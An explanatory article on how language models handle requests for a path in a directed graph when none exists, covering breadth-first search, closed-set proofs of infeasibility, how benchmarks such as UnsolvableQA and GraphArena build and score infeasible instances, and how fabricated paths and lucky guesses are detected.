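# Whether language models recognise that a requested path in a graph does not exist

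## What does it mean for a requested path not to exist, and why is saying so the correct answer?

A graph is a set of points (nodes) and the connections between them (edges). Path-finding, one of the basic problems of graph theory, means getting from one node to another along the edges. Sometimes no path exists, and an ordinary search program will detect this and report it. Language models are programs trained on large amounts of text to write answers by predicting one word or word fragment at a time. But when asked for a path that does not exist, they have often given one anyway, using edges that the graph lacks.

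### The graph and the request

In a directed graph, each edge can be followed in only one direction, like a one-way street. Princeton University's *4.2 Directed Graphs*, the companion page to a standard algorithms textbook, defines a directed path as a sequence of nodes in which an edge points from each node to the next, with no edge used twice. Node B is reachable from node A if such a path leads from A to B, so B can be reachable from A even when A is not reachable from B.

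A small example will serve throughout. The graph has six nodes, A to F, and six edges:

A→B, B→C, C→A, D→C, D→E, E→F

The request is for a path from A to F. Written out like this, the graph is an edge list. The same information fits in an adjacency matrix, a table with a row and a column for every node, where a 1 marks an edge from the row's node to the column's node:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
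|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Row D has a 1 under C, and row C has a 0 under D, so there is an edge from D to C but none from C to D. Anyone who confuses rows with columns will read every edge backwards. The format affects how hard the task is for a language model. Agrawal, Vasania and Tan (2024), in *Can LLMs perform structured graph reasoning tasks?*, used matrices because they thought listing each node's connections would make path-finding trivial.

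Neither format states which nodes are reachable from which. That would take a reachability matrix, which *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2025) defines alongside the adjacency matrix. The reachability matrix has a 1 wherever a path of any length leads from one node to the other. In the example, the entry for D to A would be 1 because of the path D→C→A, although no edge joins the two. The entries for A to D and A to F would be 0. A solver has to work these entries out from the edges.

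### Searching from A

Breadth-first search is the usual way of doing so. It keeps a queue of nodes to examine and marks each node when it first reaches it. Sedgewick and Wayne's *4.2 Directed BFS Demo* reduces the method to two steps, repeated until the queue is empty: remove a node from the queue, then mark every unmarked node it points to and add those to the queue. This takes very little time on the example.

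1. Mark A and put it in the queue.
2. Take out A. Its one edge leads to B, so mark B and put it in the queue.
3. Take out B. Its one edge leads to C, so mark C and put it in the queue.
4. Take out C. Its one edge leads back to A, which already has a mark, so nothing joins the queue. The queue is empty and the search stops.

The search has marked A, B and C but never reached D, E or F. F is therefore not reachable from A, and the instance is infeasible, meaning that no answer meets the conditions of the request. Depth-first search, which follows one branch as far as it can before turning back, would have marked the same three nodes, since both methods find everything reachable from the starting point (Aalto University, *Depth-first search*). Sedgewick and Wayne's demonstration graph also has six nodes, but all of them are reachable from node 0, so the search marks every one.

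The search adds each node to the queue at most once and reads each edge at most once, so the work grows in proportion to the size of the graph. For a program that runs the search properly, an infeasible instance of plain reachability is no harder than a solvable one of the same size.

### Why any path to F must contain an invented edge

Only three edges start in the set {A, B, C} (A→B, B→C and C→A), and all three also end in it, so no edge leaves the set. A set that contains the start but not the target, and that no edge leaves, is called a closed set. Any path from A to F starts inside {A, B, C} and ends outside it, so it must include a step from a node inside the set to a node outside. The graph has no edge for that step. No path from A to F therefore exists, and any path given as an answer must include an invented edge, which is an edge that appears in the answer but not in the graph.

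The closed set appears in the matrix as a block of zeros where rows A, B and C cross columns D, E and F. Every infeasible instance has a proof of this kind. If a target is unreachable in any directed graph, the nodes reachable from the start form a closed set, because an edge leaving the set would lead to another reachable node.

Here is the tempting wrong answer:

A→B→C→D→E→F

The proposed path A→B→C→D→E→F visits the nodes in alphabetical order, and four of its five steps are edges of the graph. The third step, C→D, follows the edge D→C backwards, so the path would be correct if edges ran both ways. A path like this, offered as a solution but containing at least one invented edge, is called a fabricated path. Shorter versions also contain invented edges. A→C→D→E→F has two, because it also follows C→A backwards, and the only step in A→F is invented. Any path from A to F must leave {A, B,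 C}, and the graph has no edge that does so.

A sequence of nodes is therefore never a correct response to this request, however close it comes. The path must start at A, end at F and use the graph's edges. Answering "there is none" doesn't supply the requested sequence, but a fabricated path supplies one only by breaking those conditions. In practice, the absence of a path is often what people want to know about. One of Princeton University's examples is garbage collection, which recovers memory while a program runs. The collector marks every object it can reach from the program's variables and frees the rest because no path leads to them. Another example is computer security, where an edge runs from one class of user to another if the first can gain the second's privileges. The graph is used to find out who can obtain administrator access, and an invented edge would raise a false alarm.

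### A path proves itself, its absence does not

Checking a claimed path means looking up each of its edges, so a path of five edges needs five look-ups, and the rest of the graph doesn't matter. Checking that no path exists means finding a set of nodes that contains the start but not the target, and confirming that no edge leads out of it. A search from the start that finishes without reaching the target provides such a closed set, made up of the nodes it visited.

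Someone who overlooks half the edges of a large graph may still find a valid path, but overlooking a single edge can lead them to declare a path impossible when that edge would have completed one. *From Pixels to BFS* (2026), which tested models on mazes shown as images, takes a similar view. It says that recognising an impossible maze requires an exhaustive check that no path exists, so it is itself a reasoning task.

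Researchers in automated planning have worked on this asymmetry for longer. A planning program looks for a sequence of actions that leads from an initial state to a goal, which is a path in a graph whose nodes are states and whose edges are actions. Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning*, want such programs to support their claims with a certificate, a proof that an independent party can verify. For the claim that no plan exists below a given cost, the certificate rests on an invariant, a property that the initial state has, that every action preserves, and that no goal state within the cost limit has. Without the costs, this is the closed-set argument: A is in the set, no edge leaves it, and F is not in it. The invariant can also hold for some unreachable states, as long as it still meets the three conditions.

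The gap between proving that a path exists and proving that none does is much wider in planning than in a listed graph. Wang and Abdulaziz (2025), in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*, point out that a plan is usually short and serves as its own certificate, since one can check it by carrying out its steps. A certificate that no plan exists can in the worst case be exponentially long in the size of the problem, unless two complexity classes that most computer scientists believe to be different are equal. This is because a planning problem doesn't list its states. It describes them by facts that may be true or false, and thirty such facts already allow about a billion combinations. When a prompt lists all the nodes and edges, the closed set that proves there is no path can't be longer than the list of nodes, and one reading of the edges is enough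 to check it. Results about planning therefore don't carry straight over to plain reachability, where proving that there is no path takes more work than checking one, but the work stays in proportion to the size of the graph.

### "No path exists", "I could not find one" and "the question lacks information"

A model's refusal to give a path may mean different things. "No path exists" is a claim about the graph, and its truth doesn't depend on who makes it. In the example, one sentence is enough to prove it: only B and C can be reached from A, and no edge leads from these three nodes to any other node.

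"I could not find one" is a claim about a search. If the search above had stopped after step 2, with A and B marked, it would not have reached F, and the claim would have been true. But the search would not yet have shown whether F can be reached, because {A, B} is not a closed set: the edge B→C leaves it. The claim would also have been true if the graph had an edge from C to F.

"The question lacks information" is a claim about the request. It would be true if the example had listed its six connections as plain pairs (A and B, B and C, and so on) without saying whether they could be travelled both ways. The alphabetical route would be valid if the connections were two-way, but no route would exist if they were one-way. The claim would also be true if the edge list broke off halfway. In either case, it would be sensible to ask for the missing information or to answer for each possibility.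 The example as given is complete, so a model would be wrong to ask for more information.

In *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) focus on the difference between unsolvable problems and overly hard ones. They treat whether a problem can be solved as independent of how hard it is for a given model. They argue that existing models often mistake unsolvability for high difficulty and produce an answer even where the contradiction is explicit. Their problems include arithmetic puzzles, competition mathematics, mazes and Hamiltonian paths (paths that visit every node exactly once), but not plain directed reachability, though the same distinction applies to it.

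One training method teaches models to answer "unsolvable" when a problem has no solution and "beyond my capabilities" when a problem is solvable but the model can't manage it. The reward for "unsolvable" depends only on the problem, while the reward for "beyond my capabilities" depends on the model's record. The model is rewarded for the second answer only while the share of correct responses among its own attempts is below a target, and is penalised for it once that share rises above the target. A model should therefore say "beyond my capabilities" less often as it improves, but if a graph has no path from A to F, "unsolvable" remains the correct answer however capable the model becomes.

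The remaining case is a graph that has no path and is also too large for the model to search reliably. Peng and colleagues' stated aims don't cover this case, because they pair "unsolvable" with problems within the model's ability and the other answer with problems that have solutions. An honest "I could not determine this" seems the best available response, though it falls short of the correct answer, and how much credit to give it is a scoring decision.

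### Asking whether, and asking for

A user can give a model a decision question, which is whether a path from A to F exists and can be answered "no", or a construction request, which is to find the path. Princeton University's page combines the two, with a question about whether there is a directed path followed by "If so, find such a path". Without "If so", the request would imply that a path exists.

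Requests to language models often leave out the possibility that no path exists. Agrawal and colleagues' standard prompt contains a matrix, the question "What is the shortest path from node A to node J?" and an instruction to return the sequence of nodes. One of their ten problems uses directed grids with no valid path, so the model has to reject the question's assumption that there is one. Only one of the ten, on whether a walk can use every edge exactly once, is a true-or-false question, where guessing would be right about half the time. Agrawal and colleagues also ran the problems with few-shot prompts, which show worked examples before the question, but the graphs in those examples all had a solution.

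Zhong and colleagues train small models from scratch to find paths. Each training sequence names a start and a target, which is always reachable, then spells out a path between them. Given an unreachable target, a model trained this way cannot continue the sequence correctly, because the format has no way to write "none".

Several of the tests compare ordinary language models with reasoning models, which are trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In principle, a reasoning model can carry out the four steps of the search above in text and find the closed set before it answers. It can also make mistakes when a path does exist. *Dualformer* (2024) reports a test of OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, on a single 30-by-30 maze that had a solution, and the model proposed a route that ran through the walls. Going through a wall in a maze is equivalent to inventing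 an edge in a graph, so a fabricated path does not by itself show that no valid path existed.

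## How are graphs built so that the requested path does not exist?

The simplest way to get graphs without the requested path is to generate graphs at random, search each one from the start node, and keep those where the search ends without reaching the target node. Most tests of language models construct their graphs more deliberately. The method matters because some constructions leave clues, such as a start node with no outgoing edge, that let a model answer correctly without searching.

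### Random directions on a grid

Agrawal and colleagues arrange the nodes of their infeasible graphs in rows and columns, with edges only between neighbours. The start is one corner and the target is the corner diagonally opposite. They describe the problem as a directed grid on which randomised directions leave no valid path, which amounts to this procedure:

1. Lay out a grid and connect neighbouring nodes.
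2. Give each edge one direction at random.
3. Search from the start. If the search reaches the target, discard the grid and draw new directions. Otherwise keep it.

An example in their appendix shows how easily a directed grid can end up with no path from start to target. The example is solvable and its edges have costs, but it is otherwise the same kind of graph. It has four rows of four nodes, and one-way edges join 21 of its 24 pairs of neighbours. If two-way edges joined all 24 pairs, the shortest path from corner to corner would take six steps. Here it takes ten, going along the top row, down the right-hand side, back to the left and then down to the bottom row. Eight of the 21 edges lie on every path from start to target, so reversing any one of them would leave no path.

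But random directions often make a grid infeasible in a trivial way. A corner node has only two edges. If each edge gets its direction from a fair coin toss, both point into the start corner with probability 1/4, and the start then has no outgoing edge. In the same way, both edges point out of the target corner with probability 1/4, and no edge leads to the target. The start avoids this fate with probability 3/4, and so does the target. The two corners share no edge, so the probabilities multiply, and at least one corner is cut off with probability

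1 − (3/4)² = 7/16, or about 44%.

That is the share among all grids. It is higher among infeasible grids, because every grid with a cut-off corner is infeasible and step 3 discards only solvable ones. A three-by-three grid has 12 edges, so there are 4,096 possible sets of directions. Of these, 2,961 leave no path between opposite corners, and in 1,792 of those (61%) the start or the target is itself cut off. On a full grid of any size, the share among infeasible grids can't fall below 7/16. Missing edges like the three in the appendix example can raise it, since a corner with a single edge is cut off half the time.

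In the matrix format that Agrawal and colleagues use, a cut-off start appears as a row of zeros and a cut-off target as a column of zeros. A model that answers "no path" because of such a row or column is right, and its reason is a valid proof. But it only had to check one row or column, so its answer is poor evidence that it could find a closed set of ten nodes. One would expect at least four of the ten graphs in each setting to be this easy unless Agrawal and colleagues screened them out, and they don't describe doing so.

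The infeasible problem also contains no solvable grids. The solvable directed grids are in a separate problem where the edges have weights, so a model could get full marks on the infeasible problem by answering "no path" to every directed grid without weights.

### Two halves with no edges between them

Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Reasoning*, wanted to know how much written reasoning a model needs as a problem grows. One of their three main problems is plain directed reachability, posed as a decision question. They generated 250 solvable and 250 infeasible graphs for each size and model, with sizes from 5 to 101 nodes. An infeasible graph with n nodes comes about as follows:

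1. Pick a start and a target at random.
2. Split the nodes at random into two halves, S and T, with the start in S and the target in T. If n is odd, T gets the extra node.
3. Add 3n random directed edges, half of them between nodes of S and half between nodes of T. If the two halves can't hold 3n edges, use the largest number they can hold.

The solvable graphs need a different procedure:

1. Pick a start and a target at random.
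2. Choose n/2 other nodes, rounded down, and string them together into a path from the start to the target.
3. Add random edges anywhere in the graph until it has 3n edges, or n(n − 1)/2 if that is smaller.

The path planted in step 2 guarantees a solution, though the added edges usually create a shorter path. In the infeasible graphs, S is a closed set by design.

Both kinds of graph have a target of 3n edges, so a solver can't usually tell them apart by counting edges. At 11 nodes both have 33 edges, and at 101 nodes both have 303. The targets differ only at 5 nodes, where the formulas give 10 edges for a solvable graph and 8 for an infeasible one. The infeasible graph can't fit even those 8, because half of them should go into S, which at that size has two nodes and room for only two distinct edges.

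The start or target is cut off much less often here than on random grids. If all edges are distinct, the start has no outgoing edge or the target has no incoming edge in about 1% of infeasible graphs with 11 nodes and about 9% of those with 101 nodes. In the rest, a search from the start must visit part of S before it runs out of nodes. S has about 50 nodes in the larger graphs.

No edge joins the two halves in either direction, so someone who treated every edge as two-way would still answer every question in the set correctly. They would find no path from S to T in an infeasible graph, and the planted path would still be there in a solvable one. High accuracy on these graphs therefore shows that a model can follow connections, but not that it respects their direction. In the six-node example, however, the same mistake produces the fabricated path A→B→C→D→E→F.

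Having some of the 3n edges run from T to S would fix this. There would still be no edge out of S, so the requested path still wouldn't exist, but a solver that ignored direction would find a route and answer wrongly. The missing edges matter less for Tomlinson and colleagues' purpose of measuring the length of reasoning. When they switched off reasoning in GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, it fell to chance level on the larger graphs, so the split into halves is evidently hard to detect without reasoning.

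Microsoft's *Code for "Reasoning about Reasoning"* lets researchers re-run the experiments with different numbers of trials and graph sizes. Unlike a fixed list of questions, a public generator also lets them create new graphs that are not in any model's training data.

### Evidence that models take shortcuts

A clue in the data does harm only if models use it, and the best-known evidence that they do comes from *Can Language Models Solve Graph Problems in Natural Language?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2023), which tested OpenAI models of the GPT-3 and GPT-4 generation. Its connectivity problem uses undirected graphs, in which edges run both ways. The researchers fixed the number of nodes, included each possible edge with a set probability, picked two nodes at random and asked whether a path joins them. They then discarded surplus questions until half of the pairs were connected.

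With this balance, a model can't beat 50% by always giving the same answer, but subtler clues remain. In a random graph, a node with many edges is more likely to be connected to any other node, so a model can guess fairly well by counting how often the names of the start and end nodes appear in the question.

Wang and colleagues built two sets of questions on which guessing from how often the node names occur gives the wrong answer. In one, the two nodes are the ends of a chain, so each name occurs in only one edge although a path joins them. In the other, the two nodes belong to separate cliques, or densely connected groups, so both names occur often although no path exists. Performance was more than 40% lower than on the ordinary questions across various settings. Wang and colleagues infer that the models relied on spurious correlations, such as the frequency of node names. The drop shows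 that accuracy on random graphs overstated how well these models could trace connections, though it doesn't prove that they used name frequency.

### Matched pairs

Adding special cases deals with one suspected clue at a time. A more general remedy is to pair each infeasible graph with a solvable one that is almost identical. In the six-node example, reversing a single edge is enough:

| Infeasible | Solvable |
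|---|---|
| A→B | A→B |
| B→C | B→C |
| C→A | C→A |
| **D→C** | **C→D** |
| D→E | D→E |
| E→F | E→F |

The route A→B→C→D→E→F is a fabricated path in the first graph and the correct answer in the second. Both graphs have six nodes and six edges, and each node's name occurs equally often in both edge lists. In both graphs, A has one outgoing edge, F has one incoming edge, and all the nodes are connected if edge direction is ignored. A model that relies only on these features will treat the two graphs alike and get exactly one of them wrong.

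The remaining clue is that D has an incoming edge only in the solvable graph. A model could learn to treat a node with no incoming edges as a sign that the path does not exist. Adding the edge F→D to both graphs removes this clue without changing either answer.

The same trick works on larger graphs. If an infeasible graph has an edge from X to Y, where the start can reach Y and X can reach the target, reversing that edge completes a path from the start to Y, then to X, and on to the target. The start can reach every node on the stretch from the start to Y, but none on the stretch from X to the target. The original edge ran from a node the start couldn't reach to one it could, so neither stretch used it, and reversing it leaves both intact.

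Random grids often contain an edge of this kind. Tomlinson and colleagues' infeasible graphs never do, because no edge connects their two halves. The proposed edges from T to S would be candidates, however.

An instance can be easy even when feasible and infeasible graphs are built in pairs. If the two graphs differ only in the direction of the start's single outgoing edge, a solver can tell whether the path exists by checking the start alone. A generator should therefore also control how many nodes the start can reach and how many can reach the target, since a solver may search from either end. In the infeasible six-node graph, the start can reach three nodes and three nodes can reach the target, counting the start and the target themselves.

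### Blocking a junction in a maze

Peng and colleagues built a dataset called UnsolvableQA, which includes mazes that they made infeasible by a small change to a solvable maze. A maze is a graph in which the open cells are nodes and two-way edges join neighbouring open cells. The method has four steps:

1. Generate a maze by randomised depth-first search, tunnelling from cell to cell in random directions.
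2. Analyse all the routes from the start to the exit and find a junction that lies on every one of them.
3. Place an obstacle on that junction.
4. Run a breadth-first search to verify that the exit is now out of reach.

Basic randomised depth-first search produces a maze with exactly one route between any two cells, so an obstacle on any cell along the route between the start and the exit would work for step 2. In a maze with loops, there may be a way round the obstacle. A program can check for this by blocking one candidate cell at a time and searching again, without listing every route. If two routes share no cells except the start and the exit, no single obstacle can cut the exit off from the start.

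The original maze and the blocked copy form a matched pair, since they differ in one cell. They match less exactly than two graphs that differ by a reversed edge, because an obstacle changes the number of open cells. The obstacle's position also affects how much a solver must explore before it can conclude that no path exists. An obstacle right next to the start may wall it in, like a node with no outgoing edges, whereas one near the exit leaves a large area to explore.

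Passages in a maze run both ways, so these instances test reachability only in undirected graphs. They would not reveal whether a model confuses D→C with C→D.

### Removing edges from a Hamiltonian problem

UnsolvableQA also contains problems about Hamiltonian paths, which visit every node exactly once, and Hamiltonian cycles, which then return to the starting node. A graph can lack a Hamiltonian path even when every node can reach every other. If the edges in the six-node example run both ways, its connections are A–B, B–C, C–A, C–D, D–E and E–F, and A–B–C–D–E–F is a Hamiltonian path. Removing C–D splits the graph in two, so no path can visit all six nodes. Removing A–B instead leaves every node reachable from every other, but A, B and F then have only one neighbour each. A node with one neighbour can only be an end of a Hamiltonian path, and a path has only two ends, so no Hamiltonian path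 exists.

Peng and colleagues generate random graphs and make some of them infeasible, for example by removing critical edges to create a bottleneck or by cutting the graph into separate components. A general-purpose solver then certifies the result.

Hamiltonian problems are harder than reachability because the search must keep track of which nodes each route has used. Those nodes determine which ones are left to visit, and the number of possible sets of remaining nodes doubles with each node added to the graph. A reachability search only needs to mark nodes as visited, whatever route led to them. The Hamiltonian path problem is NP-complete. A proposed solution is quick to check, but no known method solves every instance in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Agrawal and colleagues therefore left Hamiltonian paths out of their tests and asked about Euler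 walks, which use every edge once and whose existence can be checked with a few simple conditions.

The gap also affects models that reason in writing. In the mathematical model of language models that Tomlinson and colleagues study, a model can determine reachability by writing out a search whose number of steps grows at most with the square of the number of nodes. For NP-hard problems, including the Hamiltonian ones, they point out that the length of the reasoning can't stay within any fixed power of the problem's size unless P = NP, that is, unless every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

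Proving infeasibility is harder too. For reachability a closed set always does the job. Some infeasible Hamiltonian graphs have an equally short proof, such as a split into two components or three nodes with one neighbour each, but no such proof is known for all of them. Peng and colleagues therefore translate the question into a satisfiability problem, which asks whether some assignment of true and false to a list of statements meets a given set of rules. A standard translation for the six-node graph uses 36 statements of the form "node C comes third in the path". The rules require that:

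- each node has exactly one position;
- each position holds exactly one node;
- nodes in consecutive positions share an edge.

For a cycle, the nodes in the first and last positions must also share an edge. An assignment that meets all the rules gives a Hamiltonian path. If the solver proves that none exists, the graph has no Hamiltonian path. Peng and colleagues use the solver MiniSat, which rules out possibilities systematically. This can take very long on large graphs in the worst case, but it gives a definite answer when it finishes.

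The methods used to make these graphs infeasible also create shortcuts. If removing edges disconnects the graph, an ordinary reachability search shows that no Hamiltonian path exists. If it leaves a node with a single neighbour, that node alone rules out a Hamiltonian cycle. So a model may recognise many infeasible instances without being able to solve the feasible ones, and accuracy on Hamiltonian problems is a poor guide to accuracy on plain reachability, and vice versa.

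### What the UnsolvableQA test set contains

The UnsolvableQA test set has 899 items, of which 458 are solvable and 441 are not. A separate training set has 637. The test items fall into seven groups:

| Group | Solvable | Unsolvable | How Peng and colleagues checked the unsolvable items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes, easy | 100 | 94 | Breadth-first search |
| Mazes, hard | 100 | 100 | Breadth-first search |
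| Hamiltonian path | 50 | 50 | Satisfiability solver |
| Hamiltonian cycle | 48 | 50 | Satisfiability solver |
| Game24 (make 24 from given numbers) | 50 | 50 | Trying every expression |
| Hitori (a number-grid puzzle) | 50 | 50 | Constraint solver |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 60 | 47 | Language model, then by hand |

Mazes and Hamiltonian problems make up 294 of the 441 unsolvable items, or two thirds. The other third has nothing to do with paths in graphs. An overall detection rate on this set therefore combines results from different kinds of problems, and the maze results are the closest to a test of plain directed reachability. The easy mazes can't all come in matched solvable and unsolvable pairs, since 100 are solvable and 94 are not.

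The mathematics items have the weakest guarantee of being unsolvable. A language model planned a contradiction and wrote it into a solvable problem. Another model then looked for the contradiction, and if it found none, Peng and colleagues showed it the plan and asked again. A model that has read where the contradiction is supposed to be may agree too readily that it is there, so the manual check of the final test set is important.

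### Shuffled labels and exact checks

Node names can reveal the right answer or suggest a wrong one. In the six-node example, the tempting wrong answer is to list the nodes in alphabetical order. A model that does this will fail on the infeasible graph and succeed on its solvable partner without looking at the edges of either. Agrawal and colleagues' ordinary graphs have the same weakness, because their labels nearly follow the order in which a depth-first search would visit the nodes. To test for this, they added a version of their larger graphs with jumbled labels, and accuracy dropped.

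Jumbling gives each node a new name at random and changes nothing else. Under one such renaming (A to E, B to C, C to F, D to A, E to D and F to B), the infeasible example becomes a request for a path from E to B in this graph:

E→C, C→F, F→E, A→F, A→D, D→B

The closed set is now {E, C, F}, and the old fabricated path has become E→C→F→A→D→B, which no longer looks like an obvious path to write. Jumbling the labels also hides which nodes are neighbours on a grid. If the labels instead run row by row across a four-by-four grid, A can only be next to B and E.

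The program that generates the graphs should also shuffle the edge list. If it plants a path first and prints edges in the order it created them, the solution would appear at the top of every solvable instance. With the two-halves construction, it might print all the edges of S before those of T, which would reveal the split. Both members of a matched pair should get the same new names and the same edge order, so that the reversed edge remains the only difference.

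Once the graph is built, a program should check whether the requested path exists by running an exact algorithm on the instance as the model will see it. Adding random edges can open a path that the author didn't intend, and a renaming error can attach the request to the wrong nodes. If an instance labelled infeasible does have a path, a model that finds it will be marked wrong. For directed reachability, a single breadth-first search is enough. The program can store the path or closed set it finds with the instance, so that anyone can verify the label later without trusting the generator.

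## How is a response to an impossible request scored?

Once a search has settled whether the requested path exists, a program can mark what the model wrote. Responses to an infeasible instance fall into four kinds. These examples answer the request for a path from A to F in the six-node graph (A→B, B→C, C→A, D→C, D→E, E→F):

| Kind of response | Example | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Correct declaration | "No path from A to F exists." | Right |
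| Fabricated path | A→B→C→D→E→F | Wrong, because C→D is an invented edge |
| Admission of inability | "I could not work out whether there is a path." | Not right, but not a false claim about the graph |
| Malformed or missing answer | A response that breaks off at the length limit | Nothing to mark |

Some responses fit two rows, such as "There is no path, but the closest is A→B→C→D→E→F". A program that looks for a list of nodes will count this as a fabricated path, while one that looks for the words "no path" will count it as a correct declaration. A fixed format for the final answer avoids this. Peng and colleagues tell the model to end with either "unsolvable" or "Beyond my capabilities" if it can't give a solution. On unsolvable items, their program looks only for "unsolvable", so a model gets full credit even if its reasons are wrong.

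A missing answer should never count as a declaration that no path exists. *TSLM* (2026), a paper on training language models to explore a whole tree of possibilities, gives an example from outside graphs. On three of 100 unsolvable Game of 24 problems, the output of one comparison model grew so long that it never finished, which looked like a correct refusal.

Admissions of inability are harder to score. Peng and colleagues count them separately, as a rejection rate across all items, solvable and unsolvable, and also report the sum of this rate and a correctness score. The sum is nearly the same for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model (59.7) and GPT-5.1 on a low reasoning setting (59.1), although their correctness scores are 25.2 and 56.2. A model that refused every question would get 100, so the sum would make a poor score, and Peng and colleagues use it only as a diagnostic.

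### Checking a path edge by edge

*GraphArena* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 10,000 graph problems drawn from real networks. One of the ten tasks is to find the shortest path between two entries in a knowledge graph, a network of facts taken from Wikipedia. These graphs have up to 50 nodes and edges that run both ways.

Tang and colleagues require the path itself because a number alone can be right by luck. In one of their examples, the task is to find the largest group of authors who have all worked with each other. A model named four authors who don't form such a group, but the correct size was also four, so a program that checked only the number would have marked the answer correct.

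Their scoring has three steps:

1. **Extraction.** A program searches the response for a path in the requested format. If it finds none, the response is "missing".
2. **Feasibility check.** A script tests whether the path meets the basic requirements of the problem. If not, the response is "hallucinatory".
3. **Optimality check.** The program compares the path with the best solution, which an exact algorithm has found. A path that matches it is correct, and a longer one is "suboptimal".

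For the alphabetical path in the six-node graph, the second step first checks that the path starts at A and ends at F, which it does. The script then looks up A→B and B→C, which are in the edge list, and C→D, which isn't. It can stop there or go on to count the invented edges. In a directed graph, it must look up each edge in the direction of travel, because a script that treated C→D and D→C as the same edge would accept this path.

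The "hallucinatory" category includes more than fabricated paths. If a model is asked for a path from A to F and answers A→B→C, every edge is real but the path ends at the wrong node. The answer D→E→F also has only real edges, but it starts at the wrong node. Both answers fail the feasibility check, so a test of whether models invent edges needs to record why each path failed.

### What the "hallucinatory" category misses

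GraphArena's shortest-path prompt includes one solved example and requires a list that begins with the start and ends with the target. It gives no format for answering "there is no path", and Tang and colleagues describe no problem for which that would be the right answer.

At least 39% of their shortest-path graphs are in separate pieces, so picking the start from one piece and the target from another would have produced infeasible instances. The 39% follows from the graphs' average edge connectivity, which is 0.61. Edge connectivity is the smallest number of edges whose removal splits a graph, so it is 0 for a graph already in pieces and at least 1 for any other.

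If every problem in a test has a solution, a hallucinatory response shows only that the model failed to give a path when one existed. On the larger shortest-path problems, 19.2% of the responses from OpenAI's GPT-4o were hallucinatory when the prompt listed the edges and 43.6% when it gave an adjacency matrix. Neither figure measures what GPT-4o does when no path exists. A model could have a hallucination rate of zero on solvable problems and still fabricate a path for every infeasible one.

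The opposite mistake, wrongly answering that there is no path, is also hard to detect. The program would find nothing to extract and would presumably count the response as "missing", along with blank and garbled ones. Tang and colleagues call missing responses rare, at less than 1% in most cases. But for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72b, 74.8% of responses to the smaller and computationally easier problems were feasible and 11.7% were hallucinatory, which leaves 13.5% missing. The published figures don't show whether any of these were claims that no solution exists.

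### Separate rates for solvable and infeasible instances

A test that includes both kinds of instance allows four measurements:

- The **detection rate** is the share of infeasible instances that the model declares infeasible.
- **Solvable accuracy** is the share of solvable instances for which it gives a correct solution.
- The **mean** of the two gives them equal weight, whatever the mix of instances.
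- The **rate of false infeasibility claims** is the share of solvable instances that the model declares infeasible.

Overall accuracy, the share of all responses that are correct, depends on the mix. Suppose that model A always gives a path and solves 90% of solvable instances, while model B solves 80% and detects 90% of infeasible ones. On a test where 90% of instances are solvable, the two come out level:

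A: 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 0% = 81%

B: 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 90% = 81%

On a balanced test, they are far apart:

| | Solvable accuracy | Detection rate | Overall, 90% solvable | Overall, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 0% | 81% | 45% |
| Model B | 80% | 90% | 81% | 85% |
| Always "no path" | 0% | 100% | 10% | 50% |

If s is the share of solvable instances, B's lead over A is 0.9 − s, so A would lead by 10 percentage points on a test with only solvable instances. Balancing the test isn't enough. The last row shows that a model answering "no path" without reading the graph beats A on the balanced test.

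Overall accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model's errors are on possible or impossible requests. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) uses GraphLI, a set of logic problems in which a conclusion can't be drawn if no path leads to it from the given facts. It reports one accuracy figure for answerable and unanswerable problems combined, so a fall in accuracy on harder problems could come from either kind.

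The mean can mislead too. On UnsolvableQA's hard mazes, Peng and colleagues' figures for two small models in Alibaba's Qwen3 series are:

| | Solvable accuracy | Detection rate | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% | 80% | 40% |
| Qwen3-4B | 13.3% | 64.5% | 38.9% |

The smaller model scores higher although it didn't solve a single maze. Its 80% detection rate would be impressive only if it rarely called solvable mazes unsolvable. Peng and colleagues don't report these false claims separately, so we can't tell from these figures whether it did. A model that answers "unsolvable" at random 80% of the time would have a detection rate and a false-claim rate of about 80% each. The difference between the two rates shows how well a model distinguishes unsolvable mazes from solvable ones, and it is close to zero for random answers.

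The false-claim rate also affects how far a user can trust the answer "no path". Suppose half of model B's errors on solvable instances are false infeasibility claims, which makes its false-claim rate 10%. If 900 of 1,000 requests are solvable, B correctly identifies 90 of the 100 infeasible ones and wrongly calls 90 of the solvable ones infeasible, so half of its "no path" answers are false. If 500 are solvable, B gives 450 correct "no path" answers and 50 false ones, so 90% of them are true.

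### Did the model recognise the problem or guess?

Tang and colleagues' objection to bare numbers applies equally to a bare "no path", which is one of two possible verdicts and easy to get right by chance. The remedy is also the same: ask for something that a program can check. For a directed graph, this is the closed set. The request could read:

"Give a path from A to F, or a set of nodes that contains A but not F and that no edge leaves."

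Any graph has either the requested path or a set of nodes that includes the start, excludes the target and has no edge leading out, but never both. A program can check a proposed set by reading the edge list once. In the six-node graph, {A, B, C} passes, while {A, B, C, D} fails because the edge D→E leads out of it. Of the 16 sets that contain A but not F, only {A, B, C} passes, so a model choosing among them at random would be right one time in 16. On a balanced test that asks only whether a path exists, a random guess would be right half the time.

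Certificates used in automated planning meet the same need. Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2018), in *Inductive Certificates of Unsolvability for Domain-Independent Planning*, proposed theirs because users had to trust a planner "blindly" when it reported that no plan existed.

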